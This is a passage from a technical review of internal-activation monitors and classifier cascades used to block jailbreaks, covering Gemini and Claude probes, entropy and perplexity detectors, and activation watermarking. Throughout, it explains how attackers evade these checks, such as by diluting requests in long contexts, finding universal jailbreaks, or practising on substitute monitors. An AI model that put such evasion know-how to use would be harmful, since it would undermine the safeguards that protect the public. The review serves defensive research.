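$$f_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}\,v_h^{\top}y_j}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}} .$$

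Suppose a probe with one head gives the tokens the same scores as before, with q·y equal to 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones. Each harmful token then has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens get 99.7% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one, because it has so many harmless tokens. The result for the long prompt is −0.85, so the request still gets through.

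A rolling-window probe computes the weighted average over short stretches of text and keeps the highest. With one head and a window of ten tokens, the size that Kramár and colleagues use by default, the formula is

$$f_{\text{roll}}=\max_{t}\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^{\top}y_j}\,v^{\top}y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^{\top}y_j}} .$$

Any window inside the harmful request now scores 8, however long the rest of the prompt is. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens has almost 900,000 windows, and one misleading window is enough to cause a false alarm. Taking the maximum over single tokens can be worse. One probe that did this caught every long-context attack in the tests but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

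### What the Gemini probes missed

Kramár and colleagues chose a rolling-window probe with ten heads for their further experiments. The table compares its miss rates with those of two simpler probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Check | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
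| Selected rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The selected probe caught as many short attacks as Flash did and more of the prompts that used known jailbreaks. It missed twice as many disguised requests as Flash, which itself missed a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues call the disguised requests "adaptive red teaming", but nobody adjusted individual prompts in response to the probe's scores, so this was closer to a static test, as defined in the previous section. An attacker working directly against the probe would probably get more requests past it.

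The mean-pooled probe missed 99% of long-context attacks, as the worked example would suggest. The attention probe missed 88% of them and flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although Kramár and colleagues describe attention probes as flagging too much in long prompts. When they trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training took 22 times the resources. The rolling-window probe came close to that miss rate after training only on short prompts.

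Miss rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack counts less than half as much as a miss. At that threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security questions. Flash flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security questions.

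Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) had slightly lower error on the same weighted measure than every probe, including the selected one (2.64%). Kramár and colleagues nevertheless write that one of their probes beats all the language models they tested. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it's safer to conclude that the best probes are about as good as the two models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

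Probes may still have room to improve. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search closed roughly half the gap in error between a basic attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. But the final design missed 28% of disguised requests and 32% of attacks spread over several turns.

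### Passing doubtful prompts to a stronger check

Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% would be a serious problem if every alarm blocked a user. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with an attack. Out of a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be correct.

A cascade reduces this problem by using the probe to decide which prompts need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score f:

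$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & f\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<f<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & f\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. A cascade could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because the probe is more accurate than Flash on prompts to which the probe gives extreme scores.

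But the stronger check never runs on prompts that score below τ₁. Suppose 6% of harmful prompts fall below τ₁ and 34% fall between the thresholds, where the language model misses one in ten. The cascade then misses 6% + 3.4% = 9.4% of them. A perfect language model would reduce this only to 6%. An attacker who can push the probe's score low enough doesn't have to get past the language model. Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can do this to some probes, although it reduced the model's performance on a difficult task. So a cascade saves compute, but it can be much weaker than running both checks on every prompt.

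### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers were two separate language models, one reading the prompt and one reading the answer. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution".

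Anthropic's researchers made three changes. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while Claude is still writing. This was harder to evade but cost 50% more. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

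$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

The Gemini cascade can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone, but here the probe can only let an exchange continue or trigger a second check. Its score still strongly influences the final decision.

Since the probe works while Claude is writing, it has to judge unfinished answers, but the labels it learns from apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give the error at position t the weight

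$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where z̄_t is the averaged score there. If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

They first ran a static test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using all of the model's layers worked better than using fewer, which suggests that the Gemini probes, which each read one layer, could improve by reading more.

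Anthropic also paid people to attack the complete systems. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
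|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The probe would have been unusable if it had refused every exchange it escalated. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but the two intermediate systems in the table already refused less than 0.04%. The probe's main contribution was therefore a very large saving in computation.

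The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the new system were no better, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and the target questions changed during the project, which makes the rates harder to compare.

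Still, about 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak that got the probe version to answer all eight questions. This is stronger evidence than a static test, because the testers were attacking the working system. Paid testers also found none for the version with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak for the probe version therefore doesn't rule out better attacks.

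### Probes in other deployed models

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the month's research, noted that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had independently arrived at very similar designs. OpenAI has since adopted a related design. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" for two of its three new models, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

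OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to detect whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. They run alongside the topic classifiers from earlier releases, and any one of them can send a conversation to a second model that judges whether an answer breaks the rules. An attacker who fools only the activation classifiers may still face this stronger check. On deliberately difficult cases, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of what it was meant to catch in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, but how much the activation classifiers contributed can't be determined from these figures.

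In every round of outside testing, however, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Its testers had information that ordinary attackers lack, including immediate feedback on the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI kept this approach for its next flagship model, Astra, and says it builds on the GPT-5.6 safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers: training the model to refuse, classifiers that monitor its use, and later detection of accounts that misuse it. Much of the new work went into refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

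Anthropic seems to have kept its probes too. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and passes flagged conversations to a language model. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists probe classifiers among that model's cyber safeguards.

### How much protection the layers add

Two imperfect checks can protect much better than one if they miss different prompts. The selected Gemini probe missed 42.46% of disguised requests and Flash missed 20.65%. If their errors were independent, running both on every prompt and letting either block it would reduce the miss rate to 8.8%. If the probe also missed everything that Flash missed, the combined miss rate would be 20.65%, the same as for Flash alone.

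Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that probes add information that external classifiers miss. On attempted jailbreaks, their probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than another external classifier did, and combining the probe with Haiku worked better than combining the two external classifiers. But the test was static, whereas an attacker searches for prompts that get past every layer at once. Such prompts may be far more common among those an attacker finds than in the test data.

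The strongest reply to the previous section's argument about repeated attempts is that operators can act on alarms. If a check misses 1% of prompts, an attacker who needs 100 attempts will set off about 99 alarms. OpenAI says it may review, restrict or ban accounts that reach certain risk thresholds. If an operator banned an account after ten alarms, the chance of getting a prompt through before the ban would be about 10%. Attackers can open new accounts, but doing so makes the attack slower and more expensive.

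Serious misuse may also require many successful prompts. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If a monitor misses 19.4% of harmful turns, as OpenAI's did on its difficult cyber cases, and its misses are independent, someone who needs five harmful turns has about a one in 3,600 chance of getting them all through. This argument fails against a universal jailbreak, because the same method can work at every turn. The UK institute's jailbreaks allowed long tasks of this kind, so the calculation applies only to people who don't have such a jailbreak.

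Any harm a probe prevents is a gain if the developer would have released the same model without the probe. But OpenAI used its assessment of the safeguards to decide that the GPT-5.6 models were fit for general release. If a safeguard makes a developer willing to release a more dangerous model, the harm that gets past the safeguard results partly from relying on it.

### How far the case extends to novelty scores

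The argument that internal checks need little compute applies almost unchanged to self-referential novelty scores. Computing one Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions takes about 34 million operations, mostly to multiply by the inverse covariance matrix. That is far more than a linear probe needs, but little compared with the 8 billion operations a 4-billion-parameter model performs per token.

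The evidence on detection doesn't carry over to novelty scores, because the Gemini and Claude probes were trained on labelled examples of harm. If the Mahalanobis distance from the earlier 4,096-dimension example were used as the first stage of a cascade, 94% of harmful prompts would skip the stronger check. A novelty score could do even worse on plainly worded harmful requests that look more typical than ordinary prompts.

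A novelty score makes more sense as an additional reason to escalate. An operator could send everything the probe flags to the stronger check, plus the most unusual 1% of other traffic. This might catch a strange encoding that wasn't in the probe's training data, and a false alarm would only lead to one extra check. The operator would still need to measure how many attacks the extra 1% contained.

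Novelty scores may fail in the same way as the mean-pooled probe. A score that averages activations over a whole prompt, as the one in *AdaptiveGuard* does, may hardly change when someone adds a short harmful request to a very long harmless document. Scoring short windows would help, but each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm, as it does with probes.

The layered argument is weakest when an evaluator uses the score to measure how far a test prompt lies from the safety training data. Kramár and colleagues could weigh missed attacks against false alarms because both affect the people who run and use the service. For an evaluator, an error in either direction can distort the conclusion.

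Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts that resemble its safety training and 60% of those that don't. If 40% of the prompts that an evaluator classes as unfamiliar are actually familiar, the measured refusal rate for unfamiliar prompts will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74%. A deployed probe with an error rate that high could still be useful, because the model may refuse a prompt that the probe misses, or another classifier may block the answer. But the evaluator will report 74% instead of 60% unless someone measures the distances again by another method.

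## Whether jailbreak prompts can be told apart inside the model

Operators and evaluators can rely on a novelty score only if prompts that get past refusal training differ from benign prompts in the model's activations or likelihoods. Researchers have found several such differences, but each appears in only some kinds of jailbreak, and some nearly vanish when compared against a different set of benign prompts.

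### Rare tokens and distinctive activations

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied "evil twins", which are garbled prompts optimised to make a model respond almost as it would to an ordinary prompt. Because the two prompts have nearly the same effect on the model's output, any difference between their activations probably reflects how they are written.

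For two models with available training text, the twins relied more than the ordinary prompts on tokens that are rare in that text. They also used tokens more evenly, whereas in natural language a few tokens make up much of any text. Normalised entropy measures this evenness, and is 1 when every token is equally common and lower when a few dominate. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.80 for the ordinary prompts and 0.93 for their twins.

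Melamed and colleagues took the activation vector at each prompt's last token and found the few coordinates whose averages differed most between twins and ordinary prompts. They then trained a linear probe on those coordinates alone. Across 17 models of up to 3 billion parameters, the probes generally separated the two groups with high accuracy. The same procedure did little better than guessing when both groups consisted of ordinary prompts, so the high accuracy isn't just a side effect of picking the most different coordinates.

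Melamed and colleagues expected the twins to depend on these coordinates more than ordinary prompts do. But in most layers, setting the coordinates to zero disrupted the model's predictions about equally for both groups. The coordinates distinguish twins from ordinary prompts but aren't especially important to how twins work. An attacker might therefore be able to find equally effective prompts that these coordinates don't reveal, though the experiment didn't test that.

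Melamed and colleagues suggest that a similar probe could catch optimised jailbreaks. But their prompts weren't jailbreaks, and all came from one optimisation method that tends to produce gibberish. They acknowledge that other methods may behave differently.

### A sustained rise in uncertainty

Many automated attacks add a passage, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Newer methods write suffixes that are fluent enough to keep perplexity in the normal range. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point where such a suffix begins. At each position t, they compute the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token,

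$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\log p(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where the sum covers every token v that the model could predict. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and log k if it considers k tokens equally likely.

The detector takes its idea of a normal level from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before each user's message. It finds the median entropy there and a measure of spread, then expresses the entropy at each user token as a number of spreads above the median, Z_t. Finally, it keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

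$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t),\qquad W_0=0 .$$

The detector raises an alarm if the running total W_t, which can't fall below 0, reaches a threshold. Suppose the first five tokens of an ordinary prompt have Z values of 0.9, −0.6, 0.5, −1.0 and 0.4. The total goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.8, 0 and 0.4, so it never exceeds 0.9. A suffix of 30 tokens with a Z value of 0.5 each would raise the total by 15, even though each of those tokens is less unusual than the first token of the ordinary prompt.

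Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 prompts from five automated attacks and 1,012 benign questions and instructions, chosen to match the perplexity distribution of the more fluent attacks. On LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.46, as you would expect after this matching. The best windowed perplexity filter reached 0.77 and the detector 0.88. On five other models, the detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91, and it scored lower than windowed perplexity on only one.

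Keeping a running total seems to matter more than using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues accumulated each token's surprise (negative log-likelihood) instead of entropy, AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.92. So these fluent suffixes do affect the likelihoods, but averaging over the whole prompt hides the effect.

This mark is harder to use than the AUROC suggests. At the threshold with the best F1 score (0.82), 20.5% of the flagged prompts were benign. These figures imply that the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. Real traffic might cause fewer false alarms, since the benign prompts were chosen to be difficult. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the prompts for perplexity but not for length. A running total can climb higher over a longer prompt, so length could explain part of the separation if the attack prompts were longer.

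They also set the threshold without examples of the attack they were about to test. The detector's average F1 score then fell from 0.82 to between 0.45 and 0.49. Much of that drop occurred because benign prompts outnumbered attacks by between three and ten to one in these tests, but the detector also lost its advantage over windowed perplexity, a simpler filter that scored slightly higher.

The method also has little to detect in jailbreaks that reword the whole request, because they have no point where ordinary text changes to a suffix. None of the suffixes were optimised to evade this detector, though some were optimised to evade LLaMA Guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may look for suffixes that change the entropy less.

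### Jailbreaks that a probe classifies as safe

A jailbreak might also be recognisable by the harmful request inside it. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on harmful requests from AdvBench and safe versions on the same topics, which made it harder for the probes to rely on topic alone. For example, a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. From about the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B onwards, the probes classified nearly 99% of new examples correctly.

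He and colleagues then applied the probes to seven kinds of jailbreak. Three hide the request in a layered story, a piece of code or a task such as filling in a table. The probes classified these as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B. They classified prompts from two automated methods, AutoDAN and PAIR, as safe in the early layers but harmful in the last ones. The early results are weak evidence, because the probes became accurate only in the middle of the model.

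A linear probe measures position along a single direction. A request hidden in code could be very unusual in other directions, so these results don't show that the three disguised kinds of prompt resemble ordinary ones.

To interpret the probes, He and colleagues looked at which words the model would favour if its activations moved in each probe's direction. For two of the three types of probe, the safe direction corresponded to words like "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful direction to words like "cannot" and "Sorry". So the probes may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse. A successful jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse, so such a probe would tend to score it as safe and would be least reliable on the jailbreaks that work, which are the most important to catch.

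### How much depends on the benign prompts

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how entropy changes over the course of a prompt. They used the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into provisional predictions of the next token, and computed the entropy of those predictions. The score that worked best on two of three models was the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in a chosen direction. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 and the chosen direction is down, three of the four steps count and the score is 0.75. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models but rise in Gemma, so the researchers set the direction separately for each model.

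The table gives the average AUROC of this score at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. The benign prompts for the first column of results came from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. Those for the second came from the benign part of JailbreakBench, which covers sensitive subjects.

| Model | UltraChat and WildJailbreak | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
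| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

One JailbreakBench prompt asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Another asks for an email that gets a user to hand over their login credentials, which many people would call a request for help with phishing. But a few wrongly labelled prompts can't explain the collapse, because they would pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it, and in one comparison on Llama it was as low as 0.09.

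The score more likely responds to features such as length and wording. In the first set of comparisons, a far cruder measure, the highest entropy at the first layer, had an average AUROC of 0.93 on Llama, although the model has hardly begun to combine the tokens at that layer. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with measures of length and topic to future work. They describe their score as a comparison with a chosen benign set, not an absolute detector of malicious content. They also used only undisguised harmful requests and didn't check whether the models answered them.

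The defence *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that a measure can perform very well against one benign set and poorly against another. It measures how widely a model spreads its attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token. At the best layers, this measure separated plain harmful requests from school mathematics problems with an AUROC close to 1.

TERM uses the same measure while the model is answering. If attention becomes more spread out than it was over the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses part of the model's computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average rate of successful defence against seven kinds of jailbreak from 38% to 97%, and the model refused only 1.4% of harmless but sensitive requests. Without the comparison to each prompt's starting level, the defence still succeeded 94% of the time, but the model refused 78% of the harmless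 requests. Although the measure could easily distinguish harmful requests from mathematics, on its own it was nearly useless for preventing refusals of harmless but sensitive questions.

Dang and colleagues also plotted the activations of the seven kinds of jailbreak. The kinds lay in different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests. This makes it less likely that one region contains all jailbreaks. But the plots show only three dimensions out of thousands, and groups that overlap in those three could be far apart in others. Dang and colleagues accept that the plots can't establish whether jailbreaks share a common direction.

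### Twelve kinds of jailbreak and real users

The most demanding static test of these detectors is by Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreak, including gibberish suffixes, persuasive rewording and translation into Zulu. They tested four detectors that use a model's internals:

- MTK, which follows a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer
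- a linear probe trained on MTK's benign and malicious reference prompts
- GradSafe, which compares the parameter changes a prompt would cause in training with those caused by known safe and unsafe prompts
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations

They also included windowed perplexity for comparison.

They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the tidy, purpose-written prompts in Dolly, then applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts that people sent to chatbots. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat worked better, so smaller calibration sets did not cause MTK's false alarms.

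Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts mostly fixed the false alarms, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Vicuna, for example, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 77% to 40%. A published detection rate can therefore depend heavily on how tidy the benign prompts were.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3 with thresholds set on real traffic. The first three result columns are averages over the twelve families. One of those families is SAA, an automated attack that adds an optimised suffix to a template.

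| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | SAA, AUROC | SAA, caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.090 | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.586 | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 1.000 | 100% |

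Tehabsim and colleagues adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect to this model themselves, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the detectors. But every detector with a high AUROC does much worse at 1% false alarms than at 5%. The linear probe's average of 41.6% was the highest that any of the four internal detectors reached on any model at 1% false alarms. These detectors would therefore struggle as a public chatbot's only filter.

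MTK's result for SAA on Llama 2 shows that a method can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a low false alarm rate. Its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught only 11% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. This is close to what would happen if every attack prompt got exactly the same score and 5.8% of benign prompts scored higher. The AUROC would also be 0.942, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts would catch no attacks, while one that flags 6% would catch all of them. If the scores had instead followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 72% of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

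The SAA prompts might have had such similar scores because they all contained the same harmful request, with different suffixes. Testing 500 of them is more like repeating one attack 500 times. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different requests, using the original templates and suffixes. MTK's detection rate hardly changed. MTK caught 11% of the prompts on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 2% on Vicuna, but nearly all of them on Mistral.

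With the suffixes removed from this set, MTK caught 94% of the prompts on Llama 2 and 97% on Llama 3. The suffixes therefore hid a signal that MTK would otherwise have detected, though nobody had designed them to do so. On three of the four models, the original SAA prompts looked more benign than ordinary benign prompts, in that they had fewer malicious prompts ranked ahead of their nearest benign neighbours.

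Yet the same suffixes were obvious in the likelihoods. At a 1% false alarm rate, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the models and 25% of them on Vicuna. It did much worse on fluent attacks, which is why its average is low. The two kinds of score could therefore complement each other, but neither covers all twelve families.

Some internal detectors also missed most prompts from families other than SAA. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model caught less than a fifth of the prompts in at least one family, even though their AUROC for that family was at least 0.85. With SAA excluded, this was still true of nine pairings, eight of them because of the Zulu prompts.

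Tehabsim and colleagues also found that MTK's results depend on which reference prompts it draws. On Mistral, changing only these prompts moved its detection rate for SAA between 0% and 100%. Among about 50 random draws, the prompts in MTK's released code gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama 2. They don't conclude anything about how MTK's developers chose these prompts, but the published results probably overstate what a typical draw would achieve.

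An operator who knows about an attack can add examples of it to the reference prompts, but this can make the detector much worse at catching other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced an eighth of MTK's reference prompts with SAA-like ones, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and of the other families from 47% to under 10%.

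### Whether a successful prompt has to carry a mark

Most of these tests count a detector as successful if it flags a prompt labelled as an attack, whether or not the prompt would have worked. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automated judge had classified as harmful and found that only three contained harm that someone could act on. If failed attacks are easier to spot, counting them inflates the results. Suppose 20 of 100 attack prompts work, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but only 40% of the successes. It catches 80% of the prompts overall but misses 12 of the 20 that work.

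Nearly all the evidence also comes from static tests, which show that many existing jailbreaks differ from many benign prompts inside the model, but not that a prompt has to differ to get a harmful answer. To show that, researchers would have to find a difference that comes from whatever makes the jailbreak work, so that removing the difference would also make the jailbreak fail.

Results so far provide little evidence that jailbreak prompts can be told apart from ordinary ones inside the model. The coordinates that revealed evil twins mattered no more to the twins than to ordinary prompts. A successful jailbreak must make the model more willing to answer, but ordinary prompts have the same effect, so this change makes a jailbreak look safer. Gibberish helped identify jailbreaks until attackers learned to write fluent suffixes.

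The running total of entropy still revealed those fluent suffixes. Perhaps an attacker who removes one detectable signal usually leaves another, and a detector that combines enough signals would be very hard to evade. Static tests can't settle this, because their prompts weren't designed to remove every signal at once. Bailey and colleagues did test prompts designed that way, and several latent-space checks failed against them.

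## Whether a secret or separate check is harder to fool

When Zhang and colleagues tested MTK, their attacker could inspect both the model and the detector. Few people who attack a commercial chatbot know that much. An operator might therefore make a check harder to fool by keeping part of it secret. The operator could also compute the score with a separate encoder, so that a prompt that looks normal inside the model doesn't automatically look normal to the check.

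### What an attacker knows

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, classify attackers by their access to the check. Together with the full access that Zhang and colleagues allowed, this gives three levels:

- An attacker with full access (white-box) has copies of the model and of the exact check in use.
- An attacker with query access (black-box) can't see inside the check but can submit prompts and learn its scores or decisions.
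- An attacker who knows only the method (no-box) can build a similar check but gets no results from the one in use.

Operators only partly control which level of access an attacker has. If a chatbot visibly blocks flagged prompts, every user has a limited form of query access, because each block reveals the check's decision. An operator can avoid this by recording alarms silently and reviewing them later, but by then the model has already answered. If the check is a public guard model, anyone who learns its name has full access to it.

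### A monitor with a secret key

An ordinary probe is hard to keep secret because it relies on a direction that already exists in the model. Anyone with the same model and similar examples can train another probe and find nearly the same direction. Activation watermarking, which Aremu and colleagues propose, adds a new direction instead. The operator uses a secret key to draw a random vector w, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w when it writes a harmful answer and away from w when it writes a harmless one.

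For harmful answers, this training starts at the token where the harmful content begins and gives more weight to later tokens, since such answers tend to become more explicit. The training also penalises the model when its next-token predictions differ from the original model's, which limits the damage to its other abilities.

The monitor computes the cosine similarity c_t between w and the activation at each token of the answer. For an answer of n tokens, it then takes an average that gives later tokens more weight:

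$$T=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} t\,c_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} t}.$$

If four tokens have similarities of −0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, T is 2.1/10 = 0.21, compared with a plain average of 0.10. The monitor raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold the operator set using harmless examples. It is a latent-space check but not a novelty score, because it needs labelled examples of harm and reads the model's answer instead of the prompt.

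The key is useful because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Attackers can watermark their own copy of the model with their own key, but they learn very little about the operator's direction by avoiding their own.

### How much the key helped

Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, two public guard models that read text, and with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each check missed when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms. In the last row, the attackers had practised on a substitute for each check. They used a smaller Qwen3Guard in place of both guard models, a separately trained probe in place of the probe, and a watermark with a different key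 in place of the watermark.

| Attack | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | Probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and reworded requests | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Layered role-play | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translation | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN, static | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| AutoDAN, after practice | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

The probe's miss rate rose from 75% to 93%, although the attackers never had access to the probe. Keeping a probe's parameters secret is therefore little protection if others can train a similar one. The watermark's miss rate averaged 37% across pairs of keys and ranged from 24% to 59%.

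However, the 37% makes the watermark look better than it is. The watermark missed 68% of the AutoDAN prompts made without any practice, and an attacker can skip the practice. The other checks missed 88% to 93% in their worse AutoDAN results. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts, but it suggests that the watermark has a moderate advantage, not half the miss rate.

Practising on four substitute keys at once didn't seem to help attackers either. Only 16 of 1,000 prompts got past all four, and 6 of those 16 got past a fifth key. With so few prompts, the true success rate on the fifth key could be anywhere from 18% to 61%, so the test can't rule out a sizeable benefit.

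If the key leaks, the operator has to fine-tune the model again with a new key. That took about four hours on a single graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters, but it would take far more computation for a leading commercial model. The watermark also slightly reduced the model's performance on six of seven standard benchmarks, by at most 2.2 percentage points. Aremu and colleagues didn't test attackers with query access or full access, so their evidence covers only the level of access at which a secret is most useful.

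The reference set is the obvious part of a novelty score to keep secret. Doing so would probably add little protection to Mahalanobis distance, because any two large samples of ordinary prompts have similar means and covariances. MTK's results depend much more on its reference prompts, so both an attacker and the operator would struggle to predict how such a detector behaves.

### What a separate encoder adds

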